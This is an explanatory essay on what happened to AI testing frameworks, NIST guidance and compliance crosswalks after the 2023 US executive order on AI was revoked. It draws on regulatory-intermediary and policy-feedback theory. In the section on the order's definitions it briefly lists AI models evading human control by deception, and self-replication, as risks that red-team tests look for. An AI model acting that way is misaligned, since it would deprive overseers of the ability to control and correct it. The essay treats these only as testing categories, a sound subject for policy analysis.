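# What happens to AI evaluation frameworks when the policy they are tied to is revoked: the 2023 US executive order and after

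## The 2023 order, its revocation, and what was tied to it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order") on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It directed federal agencies to write guidance on how to test AI systems and required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

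Other people built on the order while it was in force. Researchers wrote benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring a model), companies sold test suites, and compliance staff drew up tables to show that work done for one set of rules also satisfied another. All of these are evaluation frameworks, meaning any organised way of testing or assessing an AI system. They remained after Trump revoked the order, but how each has fared since depends largely on what it had borrowed from the order and on what an executive order can do.

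### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explained to members of Congress in *Executive Orders* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general authority to issue one. An order has legal force only where it draws on a power the president already holds, either from Article II of the Constitution, which puts the president in charge of the executive branch, or from a statute in which Congress has delegated some of its own power.

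Agencies must obey an executive order because they work for the president. Companies and private citizens mostly feel its effects through what agencies then do, and a president who wants to impose a duty on a company directly needs a statute that allows it. Even within the government, Biden's order did not bind the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission. Its definition of "agency" excluded them, and it only encouraged them to act.

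An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office. A successor can revoke it with a single sentence in a new order, for any reason and without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written its terms into statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Congress never wrote the 2023 order into statute, so a later president could revoke it in the same way.

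### The provisions on evaluation

The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages, and much of it concerns matters other than AI evaluation, such as workers, privacy and health care. But the first of Biden's eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, and he tied this to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Two definitions and three sections contain most of the order's provisions on testing.

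The first definition describes AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Testers try to make the system misbehave, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. They might look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and ways the system could be misused. The definition therefore covers both a test for racial bias in a model's answers and a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

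The second definition, of a dual-use foundation model, has several conditions. The model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and apply across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden gave three examples of such risks:

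- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards for users. What counted was what the model could do underneath them.

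Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidance. NIST had to write a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and another companion to its secure software development framework. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, it had to write guidelines that would let developers, especially developers of dual-use foundation models, run red-team tests. A separate clause directed the Energy Department to build tools that could evaluate whether a model's outputs posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats.

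Section 4.2, unlike the provisions above, put a duty on developers. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, within 90 days, to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a potential dual-use foundation model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training activities and how they secured them, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the company protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written the guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

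Section 4.2 only required companies to disclose information. It set no pass mark and gave the Secretary no power to block a model that did badly. The reporting requirement also depended on section 4.1, under which NIST was to define a proper red-team test before companies reported their results. Following the NIST guidance was voluntary, so only the compulsory reporting needed the order to stay in force.

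A definition based on capabilities is hard to apply to a model that is still in training, and the interim rule used computing power instead. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer. Lawmakers elsewhere later took up similar compute thresholds.

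Section 10.1 covered the government's use and purchase of AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, 150 days to issue guidance with minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. These practices included assessing data quality, mitigating algorithmic discrimination, and continuously monitoring and evaluating systems in use. OMB also had to make recommendations on external testing, including red-teaming of generative AI, and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims, and then find a way to make agencies' contracts consistent with its guidance. A company that wanted to sell AI to federal agencies could therefore face testing conditions that no law imposed on it.

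The AI RMF's advice could also have become binding through Section 4.3. That section required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then required other officials to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory.

### What the revocation reached

Trump revoked the 2023 order in a single line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it by number, date and title as the 59th of 78 entries. In the opening paragraphs, he criticises diversity programmes and policies on the border, climate and regulation, but does not mention AI there.

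Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. Sources differ on which of the two orders revoked the 2023 order. A fact sheet of the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), attributes the revocation to the second. But the text of the second order already calls the 2023 order "revoked", and the note in the US Code, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, dates the revocation to 20 January, the day of the first order. The second order matters because it deals with everything agencies had done while the 2023 order was in force.

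After the revocation on 20 January, agencies were no longer under presidential orders to finish their remaining tasks, including the push to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce no longer had orders to collect red-team results, and federal reporting no longer used the two definitions and the thresholds. Voluntary agreements between developers and a testing centre in the Commerce Department partly replaced the required reporting.

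Documents that agencies had already issued stayed in place after the revocation. They included the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as the companion that section 4.1 called for, and OMB's memoranda to agencies. A document can outlast the order that prompted it, so a president who wants the documents withdrawn has to ask for that separately. Richards recounts that when Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them.

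Trump asked twice. On 20 January he told two White House policy directors to review all actions taken under any of the 78 revoked items. The order of 23 January then set out a procedure for AI in particular:

1. Three presidential advisers, for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security, review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies took under the 2023 order.
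2. Together with the agencies, they identify any that conflict with a new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.
3. The head of the agency concerned suspends, revises or rescinds the action, or proposes to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where this takes time, officials grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permit until it is done.

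OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda. The wider review had to begin "immediately" but had no deadline for finishing, and a document remains in effect unless an adviser flags it and an agency head withdraws it. But "dominance" is a loose enough standard that a motivated official could probably find a conflict in almost any document.

Other frameworks, laws and evaluation work never depended on the order. NIST had published the AI RMF in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. In his passage on civil rights, Biden cited the AI RMF, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and an executive order on racial equity as foundations, and Trump revoked only the last of these. He could not revoke statutes. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a future president could use it to demand test results again, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative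 Act of 2020 also remains in force. Biden had also relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in a White House letter of 17 March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. Work outside the government was also unaffected by the revocation, because Biden had never required universities to write benchmarks or companies to sell tests.

### The case for revoking and the case for keeping

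According to the White House fact sheet, Biden had established "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The administration also argued that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, highlighted the same two points in its summary. Trump used similarly strong language in December 2025, when he described the 2023 order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in a further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

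Biden had argued the opposite in the order's opening sections. He said that AI could bring great benefits but could also worsen fraud, discrimination and threats to national security, and that getting the benefits required reducing the risks. Testing before and after release, in his view, would show whether systems work as intended and resist misuse. He presented testing as a way to address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits, so he too accepted that safety rules can reduce the benefits too much, and the disagreement is over whether the order's rules did so.

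The claim that the order was burdensome looks overstated for its testing provisions. Only section 4.2 put a testing-related duty directly on developers. That duty was to report, and for most kinds of model it applied only above a very high level of computing power. The fact sheet gives no estimate of compliance costs. The complaint is stronger against the requirements the order was leading toward, since Biden had asked officials to make some voluntary guidelines mandatory and to write others into contracts.

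The charge of ideology applies to some tests but not others. Biden's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, and the minimum practices for agencies included assessing disparate impacts on different groups. A new administration hostile to diversity programmes was bound to object to these. But its stated reasons include no objection to checking whether a model helps people build biological weapons, and officials had to judge the old actions against aims that included national security. Going by the wording alone, tests of dangerous capabilities were more likely to survive the review than tests of bias.

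### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders are never revoked. Much of the statistical work on how long they last builds on *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017), which applied survival analysis, a method for studying durations, to orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. It found that an order's longevity depends on its own fixed characteristics and on the later political climate. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to cover nearly 6,500 orders through January 2021 and found that 74% had never been revoked by a president. The chance of revocation in the next presidential term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed while one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports a somewhat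 higher revocation rate of 31% for orders issued from 1949 to 2013, with another 21% amended.

Lowande and Poznansky also separated orders whose results a successor can hardly undo, such as a sale of land or the release of classified files, from the rest. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. The 2023 order probably belongs in the second group, since it mostly told agencies to write documents and start processes. Some of what agencies wrote is more durable than the order was, though. No president can make a declassified document secret again. Similarly, NIST can withdraw a published testing guide, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it.

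At the start of his second term, Trump revoked far more of his predecessor's executive orders than the historical pattern would suggest. Of the 78 items he revoked on the first day, 67 were executive orders. That was 41% of the 162 orders Biden had signed, by the count in the Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year* (2025). The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked six more in March, which raised the share to 45%. *Between Two Fires* reports that Trump revoked eleven of Obama's orders when he first took office in 2017, or about 4% of the 276 Obama had signed.

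In *Left, Right, Left*, a 2026 dissertation covering 8,304 orders and memoranda from 1945 to 2025, Laine found that presidents have increasingly aimed their reversals at questions of values and identity since 1995. The strongest predictors of reversal were a policy's age, its history of earlier reversals, and the directive's visibility. The 2023 order was highly visible, and Trump had promised to revoke it. For anyone tying a test to the order in 2024, that promise was more informative than the 11% figure.

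### Anchors, crosswalks and unanchored tests

An evaluation framework depends on its anchor, the outside text or institution from which it takes its categories, authority or customers. Suppose a company sells a test suite with three modules, on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, copied from the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's 2023 order. The order is the anchor for the suite's categories. If the buyers are federal contractors who need to satisfy an agency, that agency's purchasing rules are a second anchor, and the order and the rules can stop applying at different times.

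A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one framework to items in another. One row might pair "assessing data quality", from section 10.1, with the corresponding item in the AI RMF, so that an agency that has checked its data once can cite the same check under both. If one of the two texts loses its force, the agency can still cite the check under the other.

A test is unanchored if it still exists after the only text requiring it has been revoked. For example, a developer might have built a self-replication test in 2024 only because section 4.2 required such results. The test still worked on 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation, but no official was expecting the result. If the developer had also committed to the test in its own safety policy, the test would have remained anchored, though more weakly, because the company can change that policy at any time.

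## The theory of regulatory intermediaries and what it predicts

A president who wants AI systems tested has to rely on others to do it, as Biden relied on NIST. Political scientists call such bodies regulatory intermediaries. They stand between a rule-maker and those who must follow the rule, and they interpret, test, certify or monitor. Research on how intermediaries gain and lose power gives some idea of which tests are likely to survive when the rule-maker withdraws.

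### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Most accounts of regulation describe two parties, a regulator who makes a rule and a target who must follow it. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add an intermediary between them and write the relation as R → I → T, hence the name "RIT model". They define an intermediary as any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does.

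This definition is very broad. The regulator can be a private body, such as the Marine Stewardship Council, which writes voluntary rules for sustainable fishing and relies on independent auditors to certify fisheries against them. The intermediary can be a government agency. No one has to appoint the intermediary either. For example, a regulator may make companies disclose information, expecting campaigners to use it against the companies, without ever speaking to the campaigners.

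Regulators turn to intermediaries for things they lack themselves, which Abbott and colleagues sort into four groups:

- operational capacity, such as staff, equipment and access to the targets
- expertise in the subject and in how targets behave
- independence from the target, the regulator or both, which makes a finding credible
- legitimacy in the eyes of the targets or the public

Independence comes in degrees. A testing firm can be legally separate from an AI developer but still depend on it for fees or for permission to use the model.

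After a regulator adopts a rule, intermediaries turn it into guides and procedures, advise targets on how to comply, check whether they do, and sometimes punish them, for example by withdrawing a label. They also tell the regulator what is not working, which influences the next version of the rule. Abbott and colleagues expect intermediaries to do the most interpreting where rules are broad or ambiguous. The 2023 order was such a case, since it defined red-teaming in general terms.

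Intermediaries often form chains. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to check all food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do the checking. Chains can also run side by side. A food company may have to meet the rules of several national regulators, an industry scheme and a private standard at once. The same auditor may check compliance with more than one of these, so it can lose one regulator and still have work.

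### Who fills the roles in AI evaluation

NIST fills two of the roles. For the president, it was an intermediary that turned a general instruction into usable guidance. But for a company that builds a test suite from NIST's categories, NIST is the rule-maker, even though its rules are voluntary. Abbott and colleagues use the term "secondary regulator" for an intermediary with this much freedom to interpret its instructions. The other actors are easier to assign to a single role, though several depend on the targets for money or access.

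| Actor | Role | Main contribution | Source of money or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Intermediary for the president, secondary regulator for those who use its guidance | Expertise, legitimacy | Federal budget |
| The government's testing centre | Intermediary that runs tests | Expertise, operational capacity | Federal budget, with access from developers |
| Benchmark authors | Informal intermediaries, if a rule-maker or a target uses their scores | Expertise | Universities, grants, companies |
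| Test vendors | Intermediaries that help targets comply | Operational capacity | Customers, often the targets |
| Auditors | Intermediaries that check and certify | Independence | Usually the audited company |
| Developers | Targets, and their own intermediaries when they test their own models | Access to the model | Their own revenue and investors |

The last row describes much of current practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some offer a choice). In the model's notation, self-assessment is R → I = T. The reporting duty in section 4.2 of the 2023 order worked the same way.

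Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that external evaluation typically happens when a frontier company opts in or commissions and pays for it. Either way, the company controls the terms, which can include what the evaluator may see and publish and how long the work may take.

Other researchers have proposed intermediaries that developers would find harder to control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the RIT model to companies that rent out computing power. As *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes the argument, these companies could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules by cutting off access. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) adds app stores, payment systems and insurers, any of which could require proof of testing as a condition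 of service. They would become verifiers in practice, but the paper leaves open who would govern them.

### Formal and informal intermediaries

A benchmark author whom no official has ever contacted and an auditor on a state register can both affect what a developer does. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, separate two things that "formal" can mean. An intermediary may be more or less official, depending on whether a recognised authority endorses it. Its procedures may also be more or less formalised, meaning that someone has written them down. Combining the two gives four types:

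- Formal intermediation is official and written down, such as an audit by a registered auditor following a set procedure.
- Interpretive intermediation is official, but its methods are not written down, as when an agency has a mandate to test models and decides for itself how.
- Alternative intermediation has written procedures but no official standing. A benchmark with published questions and scoring rules is an example.
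- Emergent intermediation has neither, like the informal advice of a consultant.

In practice these types differ by degree, and an intermediary can move from one to another. Brès and colleagues suggest that informal roles may be even more important than formal ones, because intermediaries run into problems that the rule-maker did not foresee. Intermediaries may quietly support a rule, or end up "gradually transforming or emptying its content".

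Revoking the order removes an official mandate. A benchmark's author never had one, but much of the benchmark's audience may have come to it because they expected the order to matter.

### Capture

In the RIT model, capture means that one actor dominates another and restricts the other's freedom to do its job. In the textbook case, the target dominates the regulator. An independent intermediary can make this harder, because the target then has to win over both the regulator and the intermediary, but the intermediary can also be vulnerable to capture itself.

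The usual problem arises when the target chooses and pays the intermediary. The intermediary then has a reason to please the target, and the target can shop around for a lenient one. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, found a version of this problem in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an annual independent audit. Under the detailed rules, the platform first proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. An auditor who has comments on those benchmarks can record the comments and still deliver a positive conclusion. Terzis and colleagues warn that platforms may come to pick auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet.

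*Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists further pressures on auditors whom technology companies hire, including nondisclosure agreements and competition for business. It proposes having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, with a public board to oversee them. A central fund would do little about two other problems that Kalkar and colleagues report: the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, and many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with the staff of the companies they examine.

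Intermediaries can also capture regulators, usually by pressing for rules that create work for themselves. Terzis and colleagues give a Victorian example. The accountants Deloitte and Waterhouse, whose names survive in two of today's four largest audit firms, co-wrote Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868. The Act required a form of double-entry accounting in which their firms specialised, and both became major auditors of railways. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the EU's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could similarly shift regulatory power to private actors.

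Finally, a regulator can dominate its intermediary. This may help if it keeps the intermediary from drifting towards the targets, but it can also stop the intermediary from following its own professional norms. This form of capture seems the most relevant to NIST and the testing centre, because a president who revokes an order still controls the agencies that carried it out and can redirect them.

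*AI Gatekeepers* (2026) is a working paper on firms that help companies show that they comply with AI rules. According to a summary on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026), these firms signal quality and monitor clients much as gatekeepers in financial markets do. *AI Gatekeepers* nevertheless opposes making them strictly liable for their clients' failures, because of core differences between the two groups, and prefers rules on transparency and governance. According to the same summary, such firms appeared because US states and the EU had begun to regulate some uses of AI. If so, many of them depend on such rules existing.

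### The credit-rating case

*Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017), published in the journal issue that introduced the RIT model, examines regulators' attempts to stop relying on credit rating agencies as intermediaries. Agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. US regulators first wrote these grades into their rules in the 1930s and did so widely from the 1970s, for instance to restrict risky investments by financial institutions. By 2004, according to the paper, at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings.

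Borrowers pay credit rating agencies for their own ratings, and these fees make up 80 to 95% of the agencies' income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies rated mortgage-backed securities far too highly. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal regulators a year to remove ratings from their rules and replace them. By the end of 2016, the regulators had carried out only a minority of the act's requirements concerning rating agencies.

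One of Kruck's two explanations is that regulators had come to depend on the credit rating agencies. After decades of using ratings, they had not built up the capacity to assess credit risk themselves, and there were few other suppliers. Where they did find a replacement, it was often the banks' own internal ratings, so the targets of regulation became their own intermediaries.

The other explanation is that removing a rating from a rule did little to reduce the agencies' power. Investors had grown used to ratings and kept asking for them, partly because other investors did. In Kruck's hypothetical example, a rule transfers ten units of power to the agencies, which combine these with their own resources to gain a hundred more over 25 years. Taking back the original ten then makes little difference. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015.

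From this he infers that an intermediary is harder to displace the more power of its own it started with, the more authority regulators transfer to it, and the longer they rely on it. He expects these three factors to multiply rather than add up.

Kruck presents this single case as an illustration, not a test, and asks for comparisons with attempts that succeeded. The case also differs from the 2023 order. Financial regulators still wanted someone to measure credit risk, so the lack of a substitute held them back. Trump revoked the reporting duty without replacing it, and a government that no longer wants a job done does not need a substitute. The argument about regulators' dependence therefore does not apply to the 2023 order, but it still matters whether anyone else had come to rely on the intermediary.

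There was little time for that to happen. Ratings had been widespread in US regulation for over three decades when Congress turned against them, whereas the 2023 order lasted 448 days. NIST's guidance was due about six months before the order was revoked, so people had only those months to get used to the finished documents. The order also gave outsiders little authority. No developer needed a certificate from a benchmark author or test vendor to release a model, whereas some borrowers had needed a rating.

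### Predictions for a regulator that withdraws

In Kruck's case the regulator stayed and tried to remove the intermediary. In January 2025 the regulator withdrew and the intermediaries were left. Strictly speaking, this takes them outside the RIT model, because a tester who works with no regulator is not a regulatory intermediary at all. But the model and the credit-rating case do suggest what to expect:

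1. *The less authority an intermediary received, and the shorter the reliance on it, the easier it is to displace.* Kruck states this as a general rule. Applied to the 2023 order, it means that few frameworks should have become entrenched through the order alone.
2. *Intermediaries that live on delegated authority shrink or change task.* This is an inference from the same argument. If an organisation has little power of its own, taking back the authority should leave it with little, unless the government finds it other work. It applies most clearly to bodies inside the government.
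3. *Intermediaries with their own expertise and paying clients survive and attach themselves to other rule-makers.* Kruck states half of this, since he expects the loss of delegated authority to matter less to an intermediary with resources of its own. That the survivors will look for another rule-maker is an inference. It draws on Abbott and colleagues' remark that auditing and certification firms often offer themselves to regulators.
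4. *Intermediaries that already serve several regulators change least.* Abbott and colleagues describe intermediaries that work in parallel systems but do not say what happens when one of those systems ends. The inference is that a test which also satisfies a state law or a foreign regulator keeps most of its users.
5. *Without a regulator, the content of tests drifts towards what the targets want.* This too is an inference. Abbott and colleagues argue that intermediaries may become too responsive to targets who pay them, and a regulator is one of the things that hold this tendency in check. Other paying customers, such as insurers, could pull the content in another direction.

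The prediction about expertise and paying clients is the hardest to test. Kruck notes that regulators have a reason to choose intermediaries that are already strong, because they need that strength. A well-funded testing organisation that was active in 2024 and is still active in 2026 might have done just as well if Biden had never signed the order. Its survival is better evidence for the theory if it visibly tied its work to something other than the order, for instance by citing another text where it used to cite the order.

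The kind of rule-maker available also matters. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028, whereas California will designate independent verifiers without requiring any company to use one, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. Auditors in Illinois will therefore have customers, while verifiers in California will still need to find their own. Both laws count as new anchors, but the Illinois law should keep more tests in use.

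If intermediaries do shrink, a later government may not be able to rebuild them when it needs them. A future president could restore the reporting duty in a day, but training people to run the tests would take longer. Carleton University's *Informing Possible Futures* (2023), a workshop paper on third-party audits, warned against taking the existence of competent AI auditors for granted and called for continued efforts to maintain their supply.

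### Policy feedback, a rival account

The main alternative is policy feedback, the idea that a policy changes politics once it is in force and can create its own defenders. It goes back to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". The standard American example is Social Security, the federal pension programme. It gave older people money and a shared interest in voting, and they have protected it ever since.

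But many policies never acquire defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, set out several reasons:

- *The benefits are too thin.* The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total. No group cared enough to defend the programme, and it disappeared into another funding stream a few years later.
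- *The benefits come too late.* Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original law delayed monthly pensions until 1942. By 1939 the programme was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid at once, and Congress brought the date forward to 1940.
- *The policy passed by a narrow margin.* A close vote suggests that the policy may not last, which discourages organisations from adapting to it.
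- *The opponents keep their institutions.* When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. The tax reform of 1986 left the old rules for passing tax bills in place, and the loopholes came back.

The testing provisions of the 2023 order do badly by these standards. Safer AI systems benefit everyone a little, in ways most people would not notice. The guidance took most of a year to arrive. Congress never voted on the order, so no member had a vote to defend. Policy feedback theory therefore predicts that the order would be revoked with little resistance. Kruck's argument from short reliance predicts the same, so the revocation alone is not evidence for one account over the other.

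Policy feedback and intermediary theory overlap most on people who make a living from a policy. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that when a policy with widely spread benefits lasts, one reason can be that it brings substantial resources to service providers, who then have something to protect. A company that sells AI tests is an intermediary in the RIT model and a potential defender in policy feedback. After a revocation, policy feedback predicts that the company will lobby for the rule to come back, if the rule was worth enough to it. Intermediary theory predicts that it will look for another rule, perhaps in Illinois or Brussels, and may never contact Washington.

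The accounts also differ on the government's testing centre. If its position rested on delegated authority, as intermediary theory suggests, it should have shrunk or taken up new tasks under the new administration. According to policy feedback, it could have carried on much as before, even without an independent source of power, if developers found its tests useful enough to speak up for it. Evidence that companies lobbied to keep the centre would therefore favour policy feedback, while evidence that it survived by switching to the new president's priorities would better fit intermediary theory.

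The content of a surviving test may also indicate why it survived. Defenders want to keep the benefits they already have, so a test that survives because of them should look much as it did in 2024. A test that survives by finding new customers should change to suit them. It might drop its questions about discrimination, for example, but keep those about cyberattacks.

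## Federal guidance documents and the crosswalks built on them

NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, but a great deal of compliance work refers to it. Some of the guidance rests on a statute and some only on the 2023 order. The Trump administration has told NIST to rewrite the AI RMF, even though it has the firmest legal basis of these documents. But in mid-2026 NIST's website still had the 2024 version of the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote because the 2023 order called for it.

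### The AI RMF and its statute

Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that it passed over Trump's veto. The Act required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI within two years, working with industry and other outsiders, and to update it periodically. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cites the Act as its basis. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts.

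The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- it does what its makers intended, and does so consistently
- it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- someone answers for it, and information about it is available
- people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean
- it protects privacy
- it is fair, and the people responsible keep harmful bias in check

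The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains categories, which contain the subcategories that most crosswalks refer to. Under Measure 2.7, for example, an organisation evaluates and documents how secure and resilient its system is. The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

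The statute limits what a later administration can do to the framework, because Congress included fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness that NIST has to define.

### What NIST wrote under the order

On 26 July 2024 NIST released four publications in support of the order: the Generative AI Profile, a profile on secure software development (SP 800-218A), a plan for international work on AI standards, and a draft on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1). NIST announced them in *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

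The Profile's official title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2024), with a subtitle about generative AI. A profile applies the AI RMF's functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. This one covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and poorly vetted components from suppliers. NIST organizes its suggested actions against these risks by AI RMF subcategory.

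One footnote in the Profile gives section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order as NIST's reason for writing the Profile, and another reprints the order's definitions of generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Because NIST reprinted the definitions rather than only citing them, readers can still use them without consulting a revoked text. However, the order's definition of dual-use foundation models covered only those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NIST left out that condition, so the Profile's definition is broader.

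NIST also deliberately limited the Profile to risks with existing evidence, excluding speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. That was a judgement about the models of 2023 and early 2024, and NIST promised future revisions. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the whole project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered the July 2024 version, though models had become far more capable since then. The Profile is still in place after the revocation, but no presidential order has required anyone to maintain it since January 2025.

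SP 800-218A also builds on an earlier NIST document, the Secure Software Development Framework, which lists good practices for writing software. NIST published version 1.1 of the framework in 2022. The profile adds practices for people who build AI models, such as checking training data for signs of tampering before using it. NIST issued the profile in final form and is not known to have withdrawn it.

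AI 800-1 was guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models from the government's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. It covered how to anticipate misuse, protect a model from theft, measure the risk before release and respond to misuse afterwards. The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, with more detail on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Trump revoked the order five days later, and the draft appears never to have become final.

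NIST finished at least one assignment from Biden's order after the revocation. The order had asked for guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. NIST published a draft in December 2023 and the final version, SP 800-226, in March 2025. It probably helped that the document had little to do with anything the new administration objected to.

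| Document | Origin | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023) | 2020 statute | In use, revision under way |
| Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | Section 4.1 of the order | Available in its 2024 version as of June |
| SP 800-218A (July 2024) | Section 4.1 of the order | Final, no known withdrawal |
| AI 800-1 (drafts of July 2024 and January 2025) | Section 4.1 of the order | Apparently left in draft |
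| SP 800-226 (March 2025) | Privacy provisions of the order | Final, completed after the revocation |

NIST had hoped its guidance would be adopted outside the US government. *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110*, NIST's one-page summary from autumn 2024, encouraged people to use the guidelines and invited them to help work them into international standards. A rule that an international body has adopted no longer depends on a US president. But NIST had only a few months to pursue this before the revocation, and standards bodies usually take years.

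### The instruction to edit the AI RMF

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies, on 23 July 2025. In it, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

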